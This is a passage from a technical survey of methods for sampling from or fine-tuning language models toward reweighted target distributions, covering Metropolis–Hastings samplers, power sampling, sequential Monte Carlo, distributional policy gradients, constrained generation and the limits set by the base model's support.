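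### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Suppose the current text is x. The sampler draws a changed text x′ from a proposal q(x′ | x) and accepts it with probability

min(1, [σ(x′) · q(x | x′)] / [σ(x) · q(x′ | x)])

If the sampler rejects x′, it keeps x and tries again. The acceptance rule uses the ratio σ(x′)/σ(x), so the normalizing constant Z cancels and the rule requires only p0 · φ for the two texts.

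The rule leaves σ unchanged because it balances the flow between any two texts. If x follows σ, the probability of being at x and moving to x′ is the smaller of σ(x) · q(x′ | x) and σ(x′) · q(x | x′), and the reverse move has the same probability. The chain's distribution also approaches σ from any starting text, provided that the chain can eventually reach every text in the support and does not return to texts in a fixed cycle.

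In the two-token example, suppose each proposal is a fresh text from the sampler that only avoids dead ends. The acceptance ratio is the proposed text's importance weight divided by the current text's, and the weights are 0.01 for Ay and 1 for Bx and By. The chain accepts every proposed move from Ay to a text that begins with B, and one in a hundred of the proposed moves back. If it starts with a text from the same sampler, it returns Ay 90% of the time with no steps, 34% after ten, 16% after twenty and 8.5% after fifty, compared with 8.3% under the target. A chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs to come close to its target.

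### Moves that suit text

The simplest move changes one token. Mix and Match, a 2022 system, uses a masked language model (one that fills in blanks) to propose a replacement, then applies the acceptance rule. Such small moves can trap the chain, because getting from "New York" to "Los Angeles" requires passing through something like "Los York" or "New Angeles", which the rule almost always rejects.

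Two other systems from 2022, COLD and MuCoLa, change all the tokens at once. They represent a text by continuous numbers, such as a vector for each token, and move these numbers in the direction that raises the target probability, with some random noise. The results rarely match real tokens exactly, so the systems convert them, for example by rounding each vector to the nearest token's vector. The theory behind these moves describes the distribution of the continuous points. After rounding, a token's probability is the total over all the points nearest to it. This total depends on the size of that region and on the scores of points that represent no text, so it need not equal the token's target probability. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* addresses the problem by defining the continuous distribution region by region.

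A third type of move picks a position, keeps everything before it and has the language model rewrite the rest. If the base model writes the new ending and the length stays the same, the base probabilities cancel too, so the acceptance ratio is φ(x′)/φ(x). *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, by Gonzalez and colleagues, uses token masking to propose valid texts and the acceptance rule to correct the bias that masking introduces. QUEST, a 2024 sampler for machine translation, rewrites text according to a reward for quality. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) describe QUEST as the method most similar to their own sampler, which needs no reward.

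### Raising the base model to a power

The power distribution raises the base probability of each whole text to a power α above one and rescales:

σ(text) = p0(text)^α / Z

The sharpened distribution, proportional to p0^α, is the usual target with the potential φ = p0^(α−1), so the reward is the text's log probability under the base model. At α = 4, a text twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the most probable text.

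Researchers are interested in sampling from the sharpened base model because several studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model concentrate on solutions that were already likely. If so, sharpening the base model directly might give the same benefit without training, rewards or a checker.

Lowering the temperature, a standard setting in text generation, sharpens each next-token distribution separately, which gives a different result from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and A leads to ten equally likely endings while B leads to only one. At α = 2, token-level sharpening squares 0.6 and 0.4 and renormalizes, which gives A a probability of 69%. The power distribution squares the probability of each whole text. The ten texts that begin with A each have probability 0.06, and their squares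 sum to 0.036. The one text that begins with B has a squared probability of 0.16, so B has a probability of 82% after renormalizing. At α = 4, the probability of A is 84% under token-level sharpening and 0.5% under the power distribution.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give the exact relationship. The power distribution's next-token probability is proportional to

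p0(v | text)^α · ζ(text + v)

where ζ is the sum of p0(ending | text + v)^α over all endings. This factor is the optimal twist function for this target. In the example it is 0.1 for A and 1 for B.

Sharpening whole texts favors B, which helps if A's endings are ten different mistakes and B leads to the right answer. But if A's endings are ten ways to write the same right answer and B is wrong, the base model is right 60% of the time and the power distribution at α = 2 is right only 18% of the time.

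### A sampler for reasoning problems

Karan and Du's sampler writes a solution in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten Metropolis–Hastings moves after each block. Each move picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block, using the base model at temperature 1/α. After the tenth move, the sampler starts the next block from the resulting text. At α = 4, the sampler produced the following percentages of correct answers. The GRPO models were trained on mathematics problems.

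| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
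| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on MATH500 for the two Qwen models and beats it on programming. Low temperature alone, however, supplies between 60% and 80% of the gain over the base model on MATH500 and HumanEval. The largest lead over GRPO is 59.8 points, for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, and 7.9 of those points arise because the GRPO-trained model had become worse at programming than its base.

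With several attempts per problem, power sampling solved more of MATH500 than GRPO did, and with many attempts it matched the base model. This suggests that it kept more variety than GRPO did. But each move rewrites half of the text so far on average, and the moves must run one after another. For a typical solution of 679 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding.

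### Faster samplers

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use particles instead of a Markov chain. They prove that temperature 1/α is the best proposal among those that look only at the text so far, because a particle's weight then changes by

sum over v of p0(v | text)^α

whichever token the sampler draws. The weight depends only on how certain the model was at that point. At α = 4, the factor is 0.96 where one token has a probability of 0.99, but 0.008 where five tokens are equally likely. To prevent a few particles from taking all the weight early on, the sampler can raise α gradually from 1 to its final value.

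With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Power-SMC scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, while the Markov chain scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long as ordinary decoding. The accuracy difference is within the noise for 500 problems, so Power-SMC's advantage is speed. Part of that speed comes from running the particles in parallel, which still takes computation. The comparison may also overstate the chain's delay, since Azizi and colleagues' calculation of the computation required assumes blocks of 64 tokens, and the chain does more work when blocks are shorter. Ahmadi and colleagues' sampler for masked diffusion language models uses a weighting similar to Power-SMC's.

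Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. For each of the most likely next tokens, their sampler draws several continuations from the base model, raises each continuation's probability to the power α − 1, and averages the results. The resulting next-token probabilities are slightly biased because they are ratios of estimates. A jackknife correction, which combines the estimate with versions that each leave out one continuation, makes the bias shrink with the square of the number of continuations. In Azizi and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 70.8% and took 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding.

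Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep the Markov chain but change where it rewrites. A solution often depends on a few choices, such as whether to use induction, and the rest of the text follows from them. If such a choice comes in the first 20 tokens of a 600-token solution, a random cut falls early enough to change it in only one move in thirty. They therefore cut more often where the entropy of the next-token distribution (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability) has just risen. In a simplified model of reasoning as a branching tree, they prove that the mixing time depends on the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens. The acceptance rule includes the probability of choosing each cut, so the target distribution stays the same.

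In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also rewrite near uncertain tokens. They skip blocks where the model is confident throughout and propose five new endings per move. Their sampler ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original chain and had the best or equal best accuracy in five of nine comparisons. But its acceptance rule omits the probability of choosing each cut point, so it no longer targets the power distribution exactly. When the sampler could rewrite any earlier part of the text, its solutions were more probable under the base model than the original chain's. Guo and colleagues think this helps accuracy, but it also suggests that the two samplers have different distributions.

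### Selecting probable texts without sampling from the target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found little difference between the samplers and a cruder method that merely picks probable texts. The cruder method should do worse if the samplers work because they approximate the power distribution. The samplers were also far from converging. As α rose, the Markov chain accepted almost only texts with higher base probability, then stopped moving. With 64 particles, Power-SMC's effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final particles had only six distinct beginnings among them. Estimates of ζ have a similar weakness, because the continuations' probabilities differ so much that the most probable one determines the average.

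Talwar and colleagues then compared Power-SMC with two kinds of best-of-N at low temperature. The simple version keeps the finished text with the highest average log probability per token. The version with copying writes sixteen texts and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most probable. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 70.6% and the version with copying scored 70.0%. With the instruction-tuned model, all three methods scored about 77%. On GPQA, simple best-of-N was slightly ahead of Power-SMC for all three models, but the version with copying was two to three points behind Power-SMC for two of them. Neither baseline matched Power-SMC on every test. The accuracy comparison did not include the Markov chain.

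They also fine-tuned models towards the power distribution to avoid slow sampling. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, this gave the best results of any method, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. For Phi-3.5-mini, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500. With the Qwen base model, training collapsed to answers that were far too short.

This collapse follows from the target. Suppose the base model gives a one-line answer with probability 10^−6, and a full solution can take 10^30 different forms, each with probability 10^−31, so the base model writes a full solution 10% of the time. Once α exceeds 1.2, the sharpened target makes the one-line answer more likely than all the full solutions together. Best-of-N avoids this problem because the one-line answer almost never appears among its candidates. A poor sampler avoids it for the same reason, so sampling more accurately from the target would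 make the answers worse in this case.

### Votes among several solutions

People often draw several solutions and choose the most common answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling can make this vote less accurate. For each problem, they drew eight solutions from the base model and compared an equal vote with one weighted by p0^(α−1) at α = 4. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for Nemotron-4B on olympiad mathematics, where accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single solution.

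Yang and colleagues give two reasons. Sharpening strengthens the most probable individual text, even when several less probable texts agree on a different answer, as in the example with ten ways to write the right answer. The same α also has very different effects on different problems. For α close to 1, the divergence from the base model is about

(α − 1)² / 2 × (variance of the base model's log probability)

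so a problem whose solutions vary widely in probability changes far more than one whose solutions are about equally likely.

These results come from reweighting eight base-model texts rather than drawing new samples from the power distribution. With so few texts and such uneven weights, the most probable text often determines the outcome of the vote by itself. Yang and colleagues compared repeated runs of Power-SMC with a weighted vote on 1,118 questions, and the answers agreed 99.6% of the time. But that weighted vote used particles from Power-SMC, so the comparison provides little evidence about reweighting base-model texts.

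Their remedy ranks the solutions to each problem by probability, bases the weights on the ranks, and limits how much the top ones can gain. It improved on the equal vote in five of the nine settings and never fell more than about one point below it. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the power distribution but adjusts α for each question. It uses a larger α when answers that many samples agree on also tend to have high probability, and reports consistent gains over a fixed α.

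### Harder problems and a few borrowed tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on newer models and harder problems. They trained three base models with GRPO and ran Karan and Du's sampler on the same models before that training. They also built a hybrid that runs both models at every step. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differ, the hybrid takes the trained model's token; elsewhere it samples from the base model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, and "greedy" means always taking the most likely token.

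| Model and test | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Hybrid | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
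| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH500 but did not consistently improve it on AIME. The MATH500 gains look much smaller than Karan and Du's partly because the baseline uses a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 without it, so the higher accuracy came from solving the same problems more reliably.

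The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. These few tokens change everything the base model writes after them, and the hybrid's solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. Fixed rules that inserted words such as "Wait" lowered accuracy. At the points of disagreement, using the base model's most likely token recovered much less of the gain than using the trained model's. The hybrid helps locate the gain, but it still requires training because it uses the trained model at every step. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for either model alone. This result is relevant to whether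 training widens the range of problems a model can solve, which is discussed later.

Slow mixing could also explain the AIME results. Zhang and colleagues divided each solution into 16 blocks with ten moves per block, as Karan and Du did, but allowed up to 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. If the blocks were of equal size, their chain made fewer than half as many moves per token. Zhou and colleagues report gains on the 2026 AIME with their better-placed cuts, and their method beats best-of-N in most settings using a similar number of tokens. These results are the best evidence that the earlier sampler, and not only its target, limited performance. However, when Zhang and colleagues restricted the moves to positions where they expected the base and trained models to differ most, Qwen3-4B still scored only 9.8%.

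The output limit also contributes to the gap between power sampling and the trained model, but cannot account for all of it. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of solutions without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Qwen3-4B solved about 10.9% of the 120 problems with power sampling. If its unfinished solutions had been right as often as the finished ones, it would have solved about 14%, still well below the trained model's 19.3%. A higher limit would also do little for a solution stuck in a loop, and the power distribution may favour loops because each repeated token is almost certain.

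A chain that mixed faster might not find the trained model's solutions either. Those solutions averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model's. If each extra token lowered the log probability under the base model by 0.1 nats, the extra length would lower it by about 326 nats, and α = 4 would quadruple that difference.

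## Fine-tuning a model to match the target distribution

Every sampler described so far repeats its extra work for each new text. Fine-tuning does this work in advance by adjusting a copy of the base model, written π, until ordinary next-token sampling from π comes close to the target. Generating a text then takes one forward pass per token, however slow the potential is to compute. Training can also carry over to new prompts, but π is not guaranteed to be close to the target there.

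KL-penalized reinforcement learning already fine-tunes a model π to match the target distribution σ, since it minimizes KL(π ‖ σ). If developers write down σ explicitly, they can minimize other divergences instead.

### The distributional policy gradient

The divergence in the opposite direction is

KL(σ ‖ π) = (average of log σ under σ) − (average of log π under σ)

Only the second term depends on π, so minimizing the divergence means making texts from σ as probable as possible. With exact samples from σ, this would be ordinary training on example texts. For a 0/1 constraint, rejection sampling can supply them, but it is wasteful if few texts pass. The distributional policy gradient draws texts from π instead and corrects for the difference with importance weights. It changes the parameters in the direction

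average over texts from π of [σ(text)/π(text)] · ∇ log π(text)

where ∇ log π(text) is the change in the parameters that raises the text's log probability fastest.

The ratio σ/π equals w/Z, where w is the text's importance weight. Because w averages to Z, the texts used for the update also give an estimate of Z. When there are several prompts, dividing by Z keeps the ones with a large Z from dominating training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends the method to translation, summarization and code generation, where each input has its own target distribution.

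Subtracting a constant from every ratio σ/π leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over texts from π. A well-chosen constant, called a baseline, makes the updates less noisy. The natural baseline is 1, since σ/π averages to 1 over texts from π. The resulting weight, σ/π − 1, is positive for texts that π produces too rarely and negative for texts it produces too often.

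Suppose π starts as the two-token sampler that only avoids dead ends. The text Ay has a ratio of 0.09, and each text that begins with B has a ratio of 9.2. Subtracting 1 gives −0.9 and +8.2, so training lowers the probability of A and raises that of B. Plain reward maximization would not change π, because every text the sampler produces is permitted and earns the same reward.

KL(σ ‖ π) mainly penalizes omissions, while KL(π ‖ σ) mainly penalizes forbidden or unlikely texts. As a result, the distributional policy gradient tends to produce models that omit little of the target but sometimes break the rule, and penalized reinforcement learning tends to produce models that rarely break the rule but omit more of the target.

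This protection against omissions holds only on average over many samples. If π writes B once in 10,000 texts, a batch of 512 has a 95% chance of containing no B, and nothing in the batch then shows that anything is missing. When B appears, its ratio is about 9,000, so it dominates the update.

### Constraints on averages

Some goals concern a model's outputs collectively. For example, a developer may want half of all generated biographies to be about women. No single biography can satisfy or violate this requirement, so it's unclear what reward to give each one.

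Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, solve this problem by choosing, among all distributions with the required averages, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If the requirements concern features f1, f2 and so on, this distribution has the form

σ(text) ∝ p0(text) · exp(λ1 f1(text) + λ2 f2(text) + …)

The requirement on averages is now an ordinary potential. To find the coefficients λ, the method draws a large sample from the base model, weights each text by the exponential and adjusts λ until the weighted averages match the required ones. It then trains the model with λ fixed.

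In their experiment, 7.4% of the base model's biographies were about women. Raising this to 50% requires exp(λ) = 92.6/7.4 = 12.5, so λ = 2.5. Every biography of a woman becomes 12.5 times more likely relative to every biography of a man, and the proportions within each group stay the same. For a requirement that every text must meet, λ grows without limit and the potential becomes a 0/1 constraint.

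Khalifa and colleagues drew the training texts from a frozen copy of the model. They updated the copy to the current model whenever they estimated that the current model was closer to the target. With GPT-2, the share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%. In another run with four requirements, the share about science rose from 1.5% to 20% and the share about art rose from about 10% to 32%. The goal for each was 40%. Business and sports ended near their goals of 10%.

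These results fell well short of the goals, even though the target is easy to sample from. If we keep every biography of a woman and one in 12.5 biographies of men, exactly 50% of the kept biographies are about women, and we need about seven drafts for each one we keep.

Fine-tuning a model to match the target distribution preserved variety better than the reinforcement learning methods of the time. When the goal was very positive text, a model trained with a KL penalty produced "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. Across seventeen tasks with a constraint that every text had to meet, Khalifa and colleagues' models came closest to the target distribution and had the best diversity overall, but some of their outputs still broke the constraints.

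### Choosing another divergence

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) generalized the method to a large family of divergences. The update keeps the same form, but a function of σ/π replaces the ratio. This function acts as a reward that changes as the model changes. The table shows its value for three kinds of text, shifted so that it is zero wherever π and σ are equal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

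| Divergence minimized | Forbidden text | Text 100 times too likely | Text 100 times too rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(σ ‖ π) | −1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| KL(π ‖ σ) | −∞ | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.69 | −0.68 | 3.9 |

When Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include a given word, the version meant to minimize KL(σ ‖ π) ended furthest from the target, even by that measure. They attribute this to noise from its very large rewards. When the goal was positive sentiment, minimizing KL(π ‖ σ) gave the highest sentiment scores and the least variety. The Jensen–Shannon version balanced alignment and diversity well in all the experiments where they compared the two. The differences between versions persisted in larger GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

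They also tested a target that the trained model could represent exactly. Minimizing KL(π ‖ σ) still reduced diversity early in training, but the model later recovered the rest of the target.

### Training on a filter for correct proofs

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* applies this approach to theorem proving. The target is the base model's distribution conditioned on the proof being correct, so the normalizing constant Z is the base model's success rate on each theorem.

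The training method uses a setting α between 0 and 1 to move between the two KL divergences. Before subtracting a baseline, it gives each proof the reward

min[(σ/π)^(1−α) − 1, 10]

An incorrect proof always gets a reward of −1. Suppose the base model proves one theorem half the time and another only 1% of the time. At the start of training, a correct proof has a ratio of 2 for the first theorem and 100 for the second. With α = 0.999, both rewards are close to zero, so training only distinguishes correct proofs from incorrect ones, like ordinary reinforcement learning. With α = 0.25, the rewards are 0.7 and 10 (capped from 30.6), so training puts much more emphasis on rare successes.

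The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check, and tested it on 200 others. With α = 0.25, the model solved more of the test problems within 256 attempts than any other method compared, and it succeeded more often than the base model on a single attempt. With α = 0.999, it matched the single-attempt accuracy of reinforcement learning but solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than at α = 0.25. Models that used a wider variety of lemmas (previously proven results) generally solved more problems with 256 attempts and fewer with one.

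Ordinary methods could also preserve some of this breadth. With α = 0.25, only three problems went from solvable to unsolved, and GRPO with a strong KL penalty did equally well on this measure. Training at low α was unstable without the cap, but the cap means the method no longer minimizes the stated divergence exactly. The evidence comes from one model and one task.

### Matching rewards with a learned normalizing constant

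In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a small additional network to predict log Z from the prompt. When π matches the target, log π = log p0 + βr − log Z for every text, where β multiplies the reward r. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. The loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to their rewards.

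To keep training stable on long answers, FlowRL divides both log probabilities by the number of tokens n. It also rescales rewards within each group of eight answers and gives a limited importance weight to texts from a slightly older version of the model. Dividing by n changes the target, because the loss is now zero when

π(text) = p0(text) · exp[n(βr − log Z)]

The effect of the reward therefore grows with the length of the answer. Rescaling the rewards also makes the target depend on the other answers in the group.

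The table gives percentages. The mathematics results are averages over six benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models, and the code results are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 23.0 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Mathematics, 32B model | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, one attempt | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
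| LiveCodeBench, 16 attempts | 49.5 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| HumanEval+, one attempt | 80.9 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 83.3 |

FlowRL has the highest averages but did worse than both PPO and GRPO on one mathematics benchmark, AMC 2023, at both model sizes. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's answers to competition problems as nearly twice as diverse as those from PPO, the next most diverse method.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to matching a distribution instead of maximizing reward. However, before the adjustments for long answers, their loss has the same average gradient as KL(π ‖ σ), the divergence that KL-penalized reinforcement learning already minimizes. The gains also depend on implementation details. Without the importance weights, FlowRL's average score for the 7B model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below both PPO and GRPO. The baselines may also have been weak. Their GRPO model scored 57% on MATH500,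 while the one in Karan and Du's experiments scored 74% from the same Qwen2.5-7B base, but with different training data.

### Finding rare bad outputs during training

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it during training. If a failure occurs once in a million texts, a training run of 100,000 texts has less than a 10% chance of including it. But a system that answers billions of queries would produce it thousands of times.

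*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* presents RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to find undesirable outputs. The second model's target is the current main model's distribution, tilted towards low reward. This target favours outputs that are bad and relatively likely, and it changes as the main model improves. The second model is trained to minimize a divergence that penalizes omissions, because any type of bad output it misses would go uncorrected. Importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch between the second model and its target. The main model's loss then combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a term that lowers the probability of the bad outputs that the second model finds.

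One test of RePULSe used two-token outputs, for which the total probability of bad outputs can be calculated exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

Other experiments used two small chat models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the average reward, including the KL penalty, and the share of outputs with very low reward. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack, but that test used only ten prompts. The experiments did not measure the accuracy or diversity of the answers.

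Each RePULSe training step takes about twice as much computation as a step of the other methods because it samples from both models. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave RePULSe half as many updates. This worked when the models were close to fully trained, but with weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, RePULSe fell well behind the other methods. The second model is also a risk because its purpose is to produce harmful text and someone could steal or misuse it.

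### Rejecting the remaining errors

Fine-tuning alone cannot guarantee that a model obeys a hard constraint. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so training can make a forbidden text extremely unlikely but not impossible.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* therefore combines training with rejection sampling in a method called GUARD. It first trains π to approximate the target, then draws texts from π until one satisfies the constraint. If π satisfies the constraint with probability A, the distribution of accepted texts, π′, equals π/A on permitted texts. Hence

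KL(σ ‖ π) = KL(σ ‖ π′) − log A

Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing KL(σ ‖ π) lowers an upper limit on both the remaining distortion and the number of rejected drafts.

Suppose training on the two-token example gives Ax a probability of 10%, Ay 18%, and Bx and By 36% each. The divergence KL(σ ‖ π) is 0.158. Rejection removes Ax and leaves Ay at 20% and Bx and By at 40% each. This eliminates the 0.105 of the divergence that came from forbidden texts. The other 0.053 remains because rejection does not correct the proportions among permitted texts. Every output satisfies the rule, and producing one takes an average of 1.1 drafts.

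The paper tested GUARD on texts that had to contain a given phrase and on stories that had to end happily after a sad beginning. GUARD needed far fewer drafts than rejection sampling from the base model and stayed close to the target. Prompting the base model to follow the constraint also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts were less diverse than the target. Training worked best when it began with texts from the prompted model and then continued with the distributional policy gradient. This avoids the early stage in which almost no sample satisfies the constraint and the model has little to learn from.

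### Using the trained model as a proposal

Importance weights can correct the wrong proportions that rejection leaves. In the example, the weight p0 φ/π is 0 for Ax, 0.05 for Ay and 0.139 for each of Bx and By. Choosing among several drafts in proportion to these weights brings the output distribution closer to the target.

The trained model can also propose tokens in a particle sampler. It even implies a twist function, because π(text)/p0(text) estimates how much the target raises the probability of a given beginning. But using π for both purposes gains nothing from resampling. Each incremental weight is then

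[p0(v | text)/π(v | text)] × [π(v | text)/p0(v | text)] = 1

until the text is complete, so the particles never receive any new information. Resampling helps only if a separate source, such as a process reward model or a partial run of the program being written, can detect errors that training left behind.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose fine-tuning draws 100,000 texts, about as many as in the theorem-proving experiment, and learning from each text takes twice as much computation as generating it. Fine-tuning then takes as much computation as generating 300,000 texts. If one base-model text in 100 satisfies the constraint and the trained model succeeds 90% of the time, fine-tuning saves about 99 drafts per accepted text and makes up for the computation it used after roughly 3,000 accepted texts. If half of the base model's texts already satisfy the constraint, making up for it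 takes more than 300,000 accepted texts.

This calculation assumes that the target stays the same. A new constraint or a different β requires another training run, while a sampler needs only the new potential. The calculation also assumes that training finds enough successes to learn from. In the experiments by Go and colleagues, GPT-2 wrote the word "Wikileaks" in about eight texts per million, so a batch of 512 texts has a 0.4% chance of containing it.

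## What the base model's support rules out

A training run can miss a text because the base model almost never writes it. If the base model gives the text a probability of exactly zero, reweighting cannot produce it with any reward or any number of attempts.

### The exact limit

The target is defined as σ(text) = p0(text) φ(text) / Z, so any text with p0(text) = 0 also has σ(text) = 0, however large the reward or small the β.

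A 0/1 reward also has limited influence among the texts that the base model can write. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities, as explained earlier, and there is a limit to how much each one can gain. Suppose a share c of the base model's answers to a question are correct. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, show that tilting by exp(r/β) multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor:

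exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c · exp(1/β))

As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1/c. If the base model solves a problem half the time, exact tilting can at most double the probability of any particular solution.

A potential excludes a text completely only if it is zero on that text. Since exp(r/β) is never zero, the target has the same support as the base model, including any bad text. In the two-token example, suppose the forbidden text Ax earns a reward of 0 and the others earn 1. Setting β ≈ 0.063 reduces the probability of Ax to one in a million, but a service that generated a billion texts would still produce Ax about a thousand times.

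### Where zeros come from

The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so in principle a language model can write any text that fits within its length limit. Zero probabilities come mainly from sampling settings. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely next tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both give all other tokens zero probability. A length limit gives zero probability to every longer text.

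These settings can remove every permitted text. Wu and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, a common combination. In the two-token example, this temperature raises the probability of A from 90% to 97.5%. That exceeds 95%, so top-p sampling removes B. After A, it removes y for the same reason. The sampler then always writes Ax, which is not permitted, while the base model produces a permitted text 10.9% of the time.

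Without such truncation, the practical obstacle is a tiny probability instead of a true zero.

### Ceilings for a finite number of samples

Suppose a sampler draws N complete texts from the base model and returns one of them. It can return a particular text only if at least one draw produced it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

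probability of returning the text ≤ N · p0(text)

This holds for any rule of selection, including a perfect reward model.

Resampling after every token allows a higher ceiling. To return the text, the sampler needs at least one particle with the right beginning after each token. At most N particles have the right beginning at any step, and each draws the right next token with its base probability. Applying the union bound at every step gives

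probability of returning the text ≤ product over tokens of min(1, N · p0(token | text so far))

Consider a solution with five surprising tokens, each with probability 0.01, and other tokens with probabilities close to 1. The base model writes it about once in 10^10 attempts. With N = 32, a sampler that chooses among complete texts returns it with probability at most 3.2 in a billion. For one that resamples at every token, the ceiling is 0.32^5, or 0.3%, about a million times higher. With 100 particles, the token-level ceiling reaches 1, while choosing among complete texts would still take about ten billion draws. (The exp(KL) rule gives the same number for a target that consists of this text alone.)

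A sampler comes near the token-level ceiling only if the twist function scores a particle far above the others as soon as it draws a surprising token, so that resampling replaces the others with copies of it. Even if this works every time, the 32 particles succeed only 0.16% of the time, because the chance that at least one draws a given surprising token is 27.5%, slightly below the 32% in the bound. If the twist function scores all unfinished texts equally, resampling copies them at random and the ceiling falls back to 3.2 in a billion.

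Both ceilings assume that the base model proposes the tokens. A sampler that draws tokens in proportion to p0 · ψ can exceed them, because ψ then indicates which rare tokens to choose. The hybrid sampler described earlier, which takes a few tokens from a trained model, can also exceed them.

### Coverage and the cost of exploration

A learning algorithm has more freedom than a sampler, since it can use the rewards it has seen to decide what to try next. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine whether this freedom removes the dependence on the base model. Their answer depends on the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimum of KL-penalized training raises the probability of any answer:

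C = largest value of σ(answer) / p0(answer)
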